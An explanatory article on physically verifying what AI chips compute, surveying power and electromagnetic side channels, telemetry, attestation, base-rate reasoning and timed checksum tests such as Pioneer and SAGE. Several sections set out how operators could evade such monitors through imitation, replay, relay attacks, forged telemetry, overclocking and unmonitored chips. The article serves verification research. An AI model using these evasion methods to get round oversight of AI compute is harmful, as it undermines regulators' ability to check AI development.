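# Using side-channel signals and tamper evidence to verify what AI hardware computed

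## Background: the signals a computation gives off and who measures them

Physical verification of AI computation means checking what a chip has computed by measuring signals such as its power draw, electromagnetic emissions or response time. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel processors on which developers train and run AI models. Interest in checking them comes from proposals to regulate AI through its hardware. Some proposals would make developers report large training runs; others would ban training above a set size but still allow the use of finished models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, that required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a rule only works if somebody can find out what the machines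 are doing, and their owner may have reasons to misreport it.

The operator runs the hardware, and the declared work is the computation the operator says it is running. The verifier is the outside party that takes measurements and decides whether the operator's claims are true. It measures side channels, which are physical by-products of a computation that carry information about it. A trace is a recording of one side-channel signal over time.

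Side channels began as a way to steal cryptographic keys. In 1996, Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that carefully timing a device's secret-key operations could reveal the whole key. Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues named the general method in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* in 1998, and a year later Kocher, Jaffe and Jun extracted keys from power measurements in *Differential Power Analysis*. By 2013, researchers were using the technique to check machines. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues detected malware on a hospital drug-mixing machine and an industrial control computer by measuring the current at the wall outlet. Their system did not address attackers who know about the power monitor and design programs to evade it, as a verifier of AI hardware must expect them to do.

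### Why power draw depends on the work

A chip is a very large collection of transistors acting as switches. Each time a switch changes state, charge moves, and moving charge consumes power and gives off electromagnetic radiation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard law for the total:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

P is the chip's power in watts. C is the capacitance of its logic, the charge its wires and transistors hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, close to 1 volt on modern AI chips, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the capacitance that switches in a given cycle. The voltage is squared because charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes a charge of CV, and delivering that charge at voltage V takes CV² of energy. P_stat is static power,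 the power used by current that leaks through the chip even when nothing switches.

Different operations use different circuits, so they change α and the capacitance being switched. Kocher and colleagues could count the sixteen rounds of a standard encryption algorithm in a smart card's power trace. At higher resolution, they could see, cycle by cycle, whether the program had taken a jump.

Power use also depends on the data, because a wire uses energy mainly when its value changes. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), Gregersen, Patel and Choukse repeatedly ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, changing only the numbers in the matrices. Power varied by up to 38%, but the running time stayed constant to about a microsecond, so a verifier measuring only time would have missed the change. They had chosen a matrix size that kept the chip below its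 power limit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an A100 experiment with much larger matrices, close to that limit, in which the chip drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower on random values than on fixed ones. The original study, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), attributes the extra power to bits flipping from one cycle to the next.

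Even the direction of the effect varies. *Hot Pixels* (2023) describes a loop of simple logical operations in which clock frequency and power both fell as the number of 1s in the data rose. Gregersen and colleagues found roughly the reverse for matrix multiplication. A verifier who wants to use data effects therefore has to measure them for the specific chip and program.

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number and how those bits are arranged. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers uses far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit integers. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that format alone changed the energy per operation 13.5-fold. The data changed it 1.88-fold, and fetching the numbers from nearer or farther memory changed it by only 4%. Their platform did not let them set the clock, so they estimated the effect of voltage from device physics, at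 about 1.5-fold.

A faster clock raises power because the chip switches more often each second and generally needs a higher voltage. Chips also adjust their clocks under load. *FinGraV* (2024) recorded a GPU whose firmware lowered the frequency after the first few runs of a heavy matrix multiplication had pushed the power up. This adjustment is how a change in the data can change the timing, as in the 4% slowdown above.

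For counting operations, energy is more useful than power. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, the switching energy of one operation is

r = α(C/N)V²

and the clock frequency has dropped out. Power is then P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second and P₀ is everything the machine draws besides the arithmetic. A power meter gives only P. The cheapest case that Kimpson and colleagues measured, 8-bit integers with every value zero, cost 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the dearest, 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible, cost 19.5. One joule therefore pays for about 51 billion of the expensive operations or about 1.3 trillion of the cheap ones, and their bound on how much work an operator could hide from a power meter grows out of that ambiguity.

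### The channels and their sensors

Timing needs the least equipment, since the verifier can measure it with a clock at their end of a network cable. Programs take different times on different inputs because they skip unnecessary steps, take different branches, or find their data sometimes in fast memory and sometimes in slow memory. Even small variations can be useful. Kocher timed a million modular multiplications, the basic step of his target ciphers, on a 1990s PC. They averaged 1,168 microseconds with a standard deviation of 12, and that 1% spread was enough to test guesses at a key piece by piece. Research collected in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reports that newer methods of speeding up text generation also make a language model's response time depend on the content. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) inferred the topic of a user's question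 from the size and timing of encrypted packets, across 28 models.

An engineer can measure power by putting a small resistor in the supply line and dividing the voltage across it by its resistance to get the current. Other sensors pick up the magnetic field around the cable. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter of that kind, built with less than €100 of components. It needs several sensor modules to measure a GPU card, because the card draws up to 75 watts through its slot in the computer and the rest through separate power cables.

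The choice of sensor also limits what a verifier can learn. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that responds to changes in current, around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. The coil works from 34 hertz upward, so it records changes in power draw in fine detail but not the steady level. A verifier can use it to recognise patterns but not to measure total energy use.

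The same moving charge also produces the electromagnetic signal. Kocher and colleagues remarked that a simple AM radio could pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices. A small probe held next to the chip can isolate the signal from one spot on the board, which a cable meter cannot do. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) got their cleanest signal between two capacitors on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and used it to steal the weights of a neural network. The attack took 15 million traces and ten days.

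A chip's heat follows its power use, but slowly and with much blurring. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) points out that heat from a computation lingers after it ends and spreads into neighbouring cores, and that processors' built-in temperature sensors are coarse. The lingering heat is useful because it is hard to remove, whereas software can clear a processor's memory between programs. Besides the built-in sensors, *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) lists infrared cameras and sensors attached after removing the chip's packaging.

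The last common channel is sound. Fans speed up under load and GPUs can emit a high-pitched whine, as Wang et al. (2025) note. PC Perspective's *a potentially more harmful coil whine issue* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers used a parabolic microphone 33 feet (10 metres) away to recover a secret key from a computer's whine. Listening is much harder in a hall full of GPUs and cooling fans.

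### Readings from inside the chip and from outside

On-chip telemetry is the set of readings that a chip already reports about itself through software, such as power, temperature and utilisation. Rahman and Tajdari used nine GPU readings from Nvidia's management library: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in and out of the card. Collecting them is free, does not slow the work, and exposes neither the model nor its training data.

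A GPU's built-in power readings are rougher than they look. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100, the sensor samples only a quarter of the running time. The same short program could register as 80 watts or 200, depending on when the samples fell. They also found an error of about 5% either way, or 35 watts on a 700-watt card, whereas Nvidia's documentation specified 5 watts. Averaging over long periods and repeated runs helps reduce such errors.

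The readings reach the verifier through software, and an operator who controls that software can invent them or replay old ones from permitted work. An operator can also falsify readings by tampering with the hardware. Yang and colleagues mention hobbyists who get past the power limit on their graphics cards by short-circuiting the measuring resistor, which makes the card measure less power than it uses. The risk depends on who is checking whom. A cloud company monitoring a customer can trust its own readings because it owns the machines and the customer controls only the programs it runs. When a regulator is monitoring the owner, Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that stops the owner from switching off the readings, altering them or feeding in false ones.

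One way to supply such a guarantee is attestation, in which a device gives evidence of its identity and of the code it is running. Typically the chip uses a secret key to sign a short digest of the code it has loaded, and the verifier checks the signature. Kimpson and colleagues write that attested monitoring firmware, which would extend this protection to telemetry, does not yet exist.

The alternative is an off-chip sensor, a measuring device outside both the chip and the operator's software, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's coil. An operator who wants to change what the coil records has to change the work itself, which usually slows the work down. But somebody has to install the sensor in the operator's building, and from then on it is a trusted component, meaning that the verifier's conclusion depends on it working correctly, whether or not it deserves that trust. Kimpson and colleagues assume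 a meter that nobody can forge, but in practice somebody has to keep it that way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* states that any shielding or jamming equipment added to a data centre needs monitoring and inspection for tampering, and the same is true of a sensor. This is why tamper evidence is of interest. It is a property of hardware by which physical interference leaves a mark that an inspector can find, as with a broken seal, though it does not stop the interference.

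Speed is the other big difference between inside and outside readings.

| Instrument | What it reads | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry as Rahman and Tajdari collected it | Nine on-chip readings | 1 |
| Nvidia's built-in power sensor, per van der Vlugt and colleagues | Power of the whole card | About 10 |
| PowerSensor3 | Voltage and current on each supply line | 20,000 |
| Wall-outlet resistor of Clark and colleagues | Current into the whole machine | 250,000 |
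| Coil of Gargiulo and Kulp | Changes in current in the GPU's power cable | 10 million |
| Probe of Horváth and colleagues | Electromagnetic field beside the chip | 10 billion |

The probe took ten billion readings a second, or about eleven per clock cycle of its target, which was enough to study individual steps of arithmetic. PowerSensor3 takes one reading for roughly every 70,000 cycles of an A100. That is far too slow to distinguish single instructions, but AI work also produces slower signals. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of its signal below about 20 kHz, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely hurt their results.

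### What a GPU does in training and in inference

The slow rhythm comes from how neural networks run. A network is a long series of matrix multiplications, and the numbers in its matrices, called weights, hold what it has learned. Training adjusts the weights by repeating one cycle many thousands of times.

The cycle starts with the forward pass, in which the GPU runs a batch of examples through the network and compares the output with the desired answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so an operator who trains in secret has a lot of energy use to hide. In the weight update, the GPU reads every weight, adjusts it slightly and writes it back. The update involves little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic, so much of the chip's arithmetic circuitry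 is idle while data move. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the update as quieter than the other phases, and it was the feature that most distinguished training in their traces.

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so the chips training them must also communicate, either to exchange weights or to combine the corrections each has calculated. *CompPow* (2026) finds that power limits how fast a GPU can multiply matrices but not how fast it can carry out typical communication. Communication can therefore show up as a dip in the power trace, unless the software runs it at the same time as arithmetic. Engineers try to overlap the two because idle chips are expensive.

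Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes. A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens (words or pieces of words) together in large matrix multiplications that keep the GPU's arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory again for each new token. With a single user, the GPU does little arithmetic per fetch, so its arithmetic circuits are less busy than in the first stage. Operators serve many users at once partly so that each fetch can be used for all of them.

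Processing a prompt during inference is nearly the same computation as the forward pass of training, so a trace that covers only that phase gives a verifier little evidence for telling the two apart. Training then runs a backward pass and updates the weights, whereas inference generates tokens one at a time. Communication between GPUs is not conclusive evidence of training, because operators also split large models across several GPUs for inference.

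## What a physical signal can be evidence for

A verifier who finds weight updates in a power trace has good reason to think that the machine was training something. This is easy to confuse with knowing which network it was training, whether the chip is the one the operator declared, or what the machine in the next rack was doing, but the verifier has not learned any of these things.

| Claim | What would bear on it |
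|---|---|
| This chip is genuine | A signature made with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip, or physical quirks peculiar to that copy |
| It ran this code | A signed digest of the code, or a correct reply to a new challenge, faster than other code could manage |
| It used this neural network | The network's outputs on inputs the verifier chose, or emissions that depend on the weights |
| It did this kind of work | The rhythm of its power draw, such as the quiet spell during a weight update |
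| It did this much work | The energy it used, or the hours it was busy |
| It did nothing else | A full account of the chip's time and energy, and of every other chip the operator has |

Proving one of these claims does not prove the next. A genuine chip can run any code, and the same code can run many different networks. Evidence that the hardware was training does not show that it produced a model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, included a training run that discarded every weight update, and the detector flagged it just as it flagged real training. The claim "it did nothing else" is the hardest to establish, because it covers everything the verifier did not measure.

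### How strong a piece of evidence is

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if that hypothesis is true than if a rival one is. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the observation, for example an alarm. H₁ and H₂ are the rival hypotheses, such as "this machine is secretly training" and "this machine is doing its declared work", and P(E | H₁) is the probability of E if H₁ is true. At a ratio of 1, the observation is useless for choosing between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for combining the ratio with what one believed beforehand, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

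posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*Probability and evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) explains that courts often tell forensic experts to report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. The same division of labour would make sense here, because engineers can measure how often a detector goes off on permitted work but have no special insight into how likely a given company or government is to cheat.

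The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses the verifier compares. Kimpson's detector learned only what declared work looks like, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared jobs unrelated to AI. Its alarm is strong evidence that a machine has departed from its declaration, but almost no evidence that the undeclared job is training.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of cheating machines and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99. Suppose also that one machine in 1,000 is cheating. Out of 100,000 machines, the detector flags 99 of the 100 that are cheating and 999 of the 99,900 that are honest. An alarm is therefore right 99 times out of 1,098, or about 9% of the time. A flagged operator has about a 91% chance of being innocent, and it would be a serious mistake to read the 1% false-alarm rate as that chance.

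An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful because it raises the estimated probability of cheating 90-fold, which is enough to justify a closer look if that takes little effort. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

Catching every cheat would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would raise it to 91%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small site with a million log entries a day, about 20 of which came from intruders. Even with perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 entries, only two thirds of alarms would be real. At one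 per 1,000, only 2% would be real, and he expected staff to have stopped paying attention by that point. A monitor that checks a GPU's power draw every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day, so with a 1% false-alarm rate it would wrongly flag an honest machine about 173 times a day.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. In the example, a machine that raises no alarm has only about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being a cheat. That figure assumes the detector catches 99% of cheats, including those trying to evade it. If a disguise cuts detection to 50%, an alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 50, but silence only halves the odds of cheating. Disguise therefore weakens the evidence from silence much more than the evidence from an alarm. In an extreme case, Kimpson left some declared work out of the recordings the detector learned from but used it to set the alarm threshold. The resulting monitor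 missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work either, so its record of no alarms looked just like that of a working monitor.

### What repeated readings add

If the errors in two readings are independent, the verifier can multiply the readings' likelihood ratios. In the example, the probability of cheating is 9% after one alarm, 91% after two and 99.9% after three. Taking more readings therefore seems to be an easy solution to the base-rate problem.

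New evidence may not be independent of earlier evidence, so Mortera and Dawid point out that when it arrives partway through a case, its probabilities must take account of what is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a British case in which the court ignored this. Sally Clark's two infant sons had died, and a paediatrician put the chance of a cot death in such a family at 1 in 8,543. He squared it to get 1 in 73 million, as if the deaths were independent, although genes or surroundings could have put both children at risk. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

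An honest machine that trips a detector because its workload is unusual will probably trip it again tomorrow. Suppose an honest machine with one false alarm has a 50% chance of another at the next reading, while a cheating machine still has a 99% chance. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and the probability of cheating rises from 9% to 16%, instead of the 91% it would reach if false alarms were independent. If the unusual workload trips the detector every time, further alarms add no evidence of cheating.

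Kimpson's data show this kind of clustering. The detector wrongly flagged 5 of 850 five-second windows of declared text generation, and each was the first window of its run, so something about starting up evidently caused the errors. In continuous monitoring, the windows also overlapped. A new one started every second, so five consecutive windows covered nine seconds of current rather than twenty-five. Kimpson's rule of raising an alarm when three of five windows are flagged filters out blips, but the three flags are not independent evidence.

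Missed detections also cluster, because a disguise that evades a detector one day will probably evade it the next. If a cheater had an independent 50% chance of escaping detection each day, their chance of lasting ten days would be about 1 in 1,000, but the chance is higher when misses cluster. A verifier who has already watched for a while therefore usually learns more by adding a different kind of observation than by continuing with the same one.

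### Imitation, replay, relay and the unwatched chip

Imitation means making one computation produce the signals of another. If two programs produce the same trace, the trace has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, and a longer recording will not help distinguish them. This is a real possibility with power, because Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varies widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the related concern that an operator might condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its physical signature, which would free the remaining hours for something else.

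To tell the two programs apart, a verifier needs an observation on which they differ. The verifier can send an input that the operator could not have predicted and check whether the machine returns what the declared program would return. The verifier can also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes partial re-running in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the work, and calls that requirement "a tall order". Passing either check is evidence that the declared work ran, but does not rule out extra work alongside it.

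In a replay, the operator presents an old signal, such as last week's telemetry, as a new one. The standard remedy is a fresh random challenge. *Remote Attestation*, by Asokan and Paverd, describes how this works with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. The verifier sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with its software digests. An old reply contains the wrong number, so the verifier rejects it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, uses the same method to show that a machine generated its evidence for the current check.

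For power readings, the random number helps only if the component that signs them also takes the measurement. Otherwise the operator can give that component old readings and get a fresh signature on them. A well-guarded sensor that the verifier owns avoids this problem because it records the current as it flows.

A relay forwards the verifier's challenge to a different device and returns that device's reply. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the idea to a puzzle that John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl who doesn't know how to play chess takes on two grandmasters by correspondence. By copying each one's moves to the other, she is sure of either one win or two draws.

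Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* calls the computer version a cuckoo attack. Malware on the inspected machine forwards the challenge to a genuine TPM somewhere else, which signs a valid reply. The manufacturer's certificate does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. Ordinary attestation shows only that a genuine TPM replied, which *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) calls existence. The verifier also wants to know whether that TPM is inside the inspected machine, which the paper calls residence.

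A distance limit is the obvious remedy. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) credits the first protocol of this kind to Brands and Chaum in 1994. The verifier times the exchange, and since no signal travels faster than light, the responder's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ c(T − t)/2

where c is the speed of light, T the round-trip time and t the shortest time in which the device could have produced its reply. An error of one nanosecond in t moves the limit by 15 centimetres. Parno found the method hopeless for the TPMs of the time, which took half a second or more to sign, with a lot of variation. Light could circle the Earth about four times while the verifier waited. An operator who had extracted the key from one genuine TPM could also give it to the malware, which would then reply on the spot with no relay at all.

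Even a perfect distance limit identifies a device only if no other candidate is within range, as De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) note in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*. A data hall may have thousands of identical chips within a few metres. Plugging a cable into the inspected machine is not enough either, because malware can sit between the socket and the security chip. De Oliveira Nunes et al. propose having a person press the same finger on the verifier's device and on the inspected one, which suits phones better than GPUs. Parno preferred a dedicated port wired directly to the security chip. A sensor on the GPU's power cable could also help, because if the GPU draws no extra power while a demanding reply is being computed, something else is computing it.

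In the last hard case, the monitored chip does only its declared work while an unmonitored chip does the forbidden work. Every signal from the monitored chip has a likelihood ratio of 1 on this question, so the verifier needs an inventory instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. To count the hours, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests electricity meters on each server's power supply, guarded by tamper-evident packaging and video cameras. This covers only the clusters that the operator has declared, and sensors inside a declared data centre can't find undeclared ones.

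### Emitted signals and signed statements

All these cases involve two different kinds of evidence. Power draw and electromagnetic emissions are unintended signals that the operator fails to suppress, and the verifier interprets them using its own knowledge of how such chips behave. An attestation is a signed statement with specific content fixed in advance.

IETF's *RFC 9334*, a reference document on remote attestation, describes what a verifier must trust when it relies on a device's signed statement. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can reliably collect and sign claims about itself. The verifier therefore trusts the manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing key, and the part of the device that does the measuring. The document warns that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, which matters a great deal when the operator owns the hardware.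 It also describes how the verifier can narrow this trust by storing the keys of particular devices instead of accepting anything the manufacturer has endorsed.

Asokan and Paverd stress that TPM attestation covers only the software as the machine loaded it. An attacker who hijacks a running program leaves the digest unchanged, and the signature is still valid.

A verifier can use an emitted signal without trusting the chip's maker, but must trust the sensor, its data link, and their own interpretation of the signal. Trusting the interpretation usually means trusting the recordings they compare the signal with. Kimpson's blinded monitor, for example, had a reliable probe but bad recordings.

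Signatures and emitted signals also fail differently. While the key is safe, a valid signature is overwhelming evidence that the device signed those claims. Once the operator has the key, the signature is no longer evidence of this, and the verifier may not notice any change. An emitted signal is rarely overwhelming evidence, and that evidence usually weakens gradually as the operator puts more effort into disguise.

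A signature is tied to a key, which could be anywhere in the world, whereas a sensor coil around a power cable measures whatever hardware that cable feeds, genuine or not. A verifier can combine the two by having the sensor sign its readings. The signature then shows that the readings came from that sensor, but somebody still has to check that the sensor is clamped around the right cable.

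## Timed challenges that test which code and hardware respond

A verifier with no sensor near the chip and no trusted key inside it can still send the machine a problem and time the answer. In software-based attestation, the device computes a checksum, a short number that depends on its own code, and the verifier accepts it only if it is correct and arrives on time. Altered code can also produce the right checksum, but the extra steps this takes make the answer late.

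Researchers developed the method for machines without security chips. Seshadri, Perrig, van Doorn and Khosla introduced SWATT in 2004 for embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. SWATT checks a device's entire memory, which takes too long on a machine with a large memory (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, *SAGE*, 2022). Seshadri, Luk and colleagues adapted the idea to PCs in *Pioneer* (2005). In their version, the machine checks only one small program, which then checks whatever else the verifier chooses.

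### How altered code gives itself away

Pioneer works as follows:

1. The verifier notes the time and sends the device a random number.
2. A small program on the device, the verification function, uses that number to compute a checksum over its own instructions and sends it back.
3. The verifier stops the clock and rejects a late reply. If the reply is on time, the verifier compares it with the checksum computed from their own copy of the program.
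4. The verification function computes a digest of the program that the verifier actually wants to run, and sends that too.
5. It starts that program directly, so no other software gets a turn in between.

The random number stops the operator from preparing answers in advance. The obvious way to cheat is to alter the verification function but keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory and compute the checksum over that copy. Seshadri and colleagues made this slow by having the function read its own code in an unpredictable order, in a loop that runs millions of times. Any read might hit a changed instruction, so the altered version has to redirect or check every one. Random reads could miss part of the code if the loop is short, but for a program of 1,000 words, about 13,800 reads leave at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing even one word.

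The checksum also alternates between addition and XOR (a bit-by-bit comparison). Doing the steps in a different order gives a different result, so the cheater can't split the work into parallel pieces. Part of the checksum is kept in the memory where the processor automatically saves its state when interrupted, so an interruption destroys the answer.

Suppose that cheating costs 1 nanosecond per loop. After 10 million loops, the altered code is 10 milliseconds late. Whether the verifier notices depends on jitter, the variation in network delay from one message to the next. With 2 milliseconds of jitter the gap is obvious. With 20 milliseconds it disappears in the noise, and the verifier has to ask for more loops. The minimum number of loops n is given by

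n > fa/o

where f is the processor's clock frequency, a is the head start in seconds that a cheater might gain in other ways, and o is the number of extra clock cycles that cheating costs per loop. Seshadri and colleagues assumed a cheater with no network delay at all and with everything already loaded into fast memory, which gave a head start of 0.2516 milliseconds. The cheapest attack they knew cost 0.6 cycles per loop. On their 2.8 GHz processor, the formula gives about 1.2 million loops, and they used 2.5 million to allow for jitter.

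The test took just under 50 milliseconds. The researchers ran it repeatedly for two hours at each of two places on a local network, and it caught the altered code every time. At one place, however, 5 of 60 honest replies were also late. The researchers attributed this to a poor estimate of the network delay, which the verifier could improve by measuring the delay just before each challenge.

### A voting machine and a stopwatch

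Gardner, Garera and Rubin (2007), in *On the Difficulty of Validating Voting Machine Software with Software*, tried to make the test simple enough for a poll worker with a clock. The worker would scratch a coating off a card to reveal a challenge, type it into the voting machine, and compare the answer with the one on the card. People can't notice a half-millisecond gap, so the researchers increased the number of loops to 8.3 billion, aiming for a gap of three seconds.

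The honest software then took 1,873 seconds on average and the altered software 1,876, so checking one machine took about 31 minutes. The researchers judged this impractical because a polling place would have to check every machine before every election. The test took half an hour partly because a human was timing it, and a computer could time a much shorter one. But cheating also slowed the machine by only 0.16%, compared with 1.23% for Pioneer. From Pioneer's figures, the researchers had expected an eight-minute test to produce a gap of almost six seconds.

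They were not certain why, but their best explanation was that their processor, a generation newer than Pioneer's, ran more instructions in parallel, so the cheater's extra instructions could often use otherwise idle circuits. If idle circuits can handle all the extra instructions, cheating takes no extra time, and adding loops does not help detect it. Gardner and colleagues also found a flaw in Pioneer's released code that allowed an attack with about half the time overhead of the fastest known one. They fixed the flaw, but a verifier can set a time limit only against attacks the verifier knows about.

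### The assumptions behind the time limit

To set the time limit, the verifier must know the exact processor, its clock speed and how fast its memory responds. Seshadri and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls all the software but does not change the hardware. An operator who owns the machine can change both. Running the processor about 1.2% faster than declared would cancel the whole slowdown in Pioneer's test.

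The checksum program must also be as fast as possible, since a cheater with a faster version could use the time saved to hide the tampering. Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that theirs was, and called such a proof an open problem. They also found places in their code where they could insert an extra instruction without slowing it down.

Pioneer rules out a relay to a faster computer by assuming that the device can talk only to the verifier during the test, for example because a single cable connects the two. *ASSURED* (2018), a design for updating the software of embedded devices, rejects software-based attestation as unsuitable for realistic remote use, such as over the Internet, partly because it relies on this assumption.

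Finally, the checksum verifies the code only at the time of the test. Pioneer protects the program that runs next by starting it immediately with interrupts turned off, but that program must then work without calling any other software. A small security scanner can run this way, but a training run would be very hard to adapt because it depends on drivers, libraries and communication with other chips.

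Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, demonstrated two general attacks on commercially available sensors. One used return-oriented programming, in which an attacker builds a malicious program out of fragments of the device's legitimate code. The attacker changes only the stored addresses that tell the processor where to go next, not the code, so a checksum over the code is still correct. The other compressed the legitimate code to make room for malicious code beside it. Castelluccia and colleagues also described specific attacks on SWATT and on a related family of schemes for sensors, and argued that these schemes would be hard to repair.

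Perrig and van Doorn, who had worked on both SWATT and Pioneer, circulated a refutation in 2010. Li, Hu and colleagues later reported four more potential weaknesses in SWATT and two of its successors, using the formal analysis in *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*. Stored addresses also cause trouble on machines other than sensors. Gardner and colleagues could not include the memory that holds them in their checksum because its contents kept changing, so they had to rewrite their software not to rely on old addresses.

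### Filling a GPU with a checksum

GPUs run thousands of threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, and a cheater can use any circuit that the checksum leaves idle. SAGE, which Ivanov and colleagues built for Nvidia's A100, therefore tries to occupy the whole chip. It runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 processor blocks and uses all the registers, which hold the numbers each thread is working on. Each thread does more checksum arithmetic while it waits hundreds of cycles for data from memory.

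Nvidia publishes little about the chip's native instructions, so the researchers worked out their format from existing programs and wrote the checksum directly in machine code. The checksum reached 99% of the chip's peak speed. In 100 runs of 100,000 loops, it averaged 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The researchers set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would exceed it.

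They then lengthened the loop by one instruction that did nothing but take up time. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the reported minimum was 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. The test could therefore detect a single extra instruction among more than 400, but running the chip 1% faster than declared would be more than enough to hide it.

This version did not include SAGE's defence against the clean-copy trick. In that defence, the program rewrites some of its own instructions in every loop, depending on the checksum so far, so a cheater would have to make the same changes in two places. But an A100 keeps recently used instructions in a cache and has no command for refreshing it. The researchers could force a refresh only by making the loop 8,342 instructions long, which was too big for the cache. The chip then spent so much time waiting for instructions that it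 reached only 75% of its peak speed, and a cheater could have hidden extra work in the idle time.

Ivanov and colleagues could restore full speed by adding an inner loop, but the verifier's processor then took between 8 and 39 minutes to compute the correct answer to a 12-second test. They believe Nvidia could solve the problem with a small hardware change that adds an instruction to clear the cache. Without that instruction, they have shown separately that the test can detect one added instruction and that a GPU can run the self-rewriting defence, but they have not shown that one version can do both well.

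SAGE puts the verifier's program on the same computer as the GPU to avoid network jitter. The program runs inside Intel's SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The verifier must therefore trust SGX and the GPU's driver and supporting software, which is awkward if the operator is under suspicion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists several published attacks that have broken SGX and similar features.

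Ivanov and colleagues also considered whether a GPU being tested could get help from another GPU. If the computer has several GPUs, they suggest checking the most powerful first and keeping each one under control while checking the next. To detect help from a GPU outside the computer, they rely on network delay, and propose shortening and repeating the test to make that delay easier to see. This works better against a distant GPU than a nearby one. If the operator forwarded the challenge to an identical, unaltered GPU in the next rack, adding 10 microseconds, the reply would easily pass the test as they ran it, because the time limit allowed 2.3 milliseconds of slack. Detecting a 10-microsecond delay by averaging would take about 50,000 runs, or seven hours, even if the runs' errors were independent. The GPU's speed would also have to stay constant to about two parts in 100,000.

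SAGE protects better against changes made after the test. It builds the user's program into the verification function, so the program starts directly after the check, and it keeps control of the parts of the chip that the program does not need. In a matrix multiplication test, the user's program ran at its normal speed after the check. The guarantee ends when the program finishes, so the verifier has to repeat the check before the next program runs.

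### Measuring how busy a GPU is

Monfared and colleagues give a GPU a puzzle and use the solving time to infer whether something else is competing for the chip. This is a more modest aim than establishing which code the GPU is running. Three of their four probes test computing power. The table gives the average solving time when the GPU was otherwise idle and when it was also running a language model.

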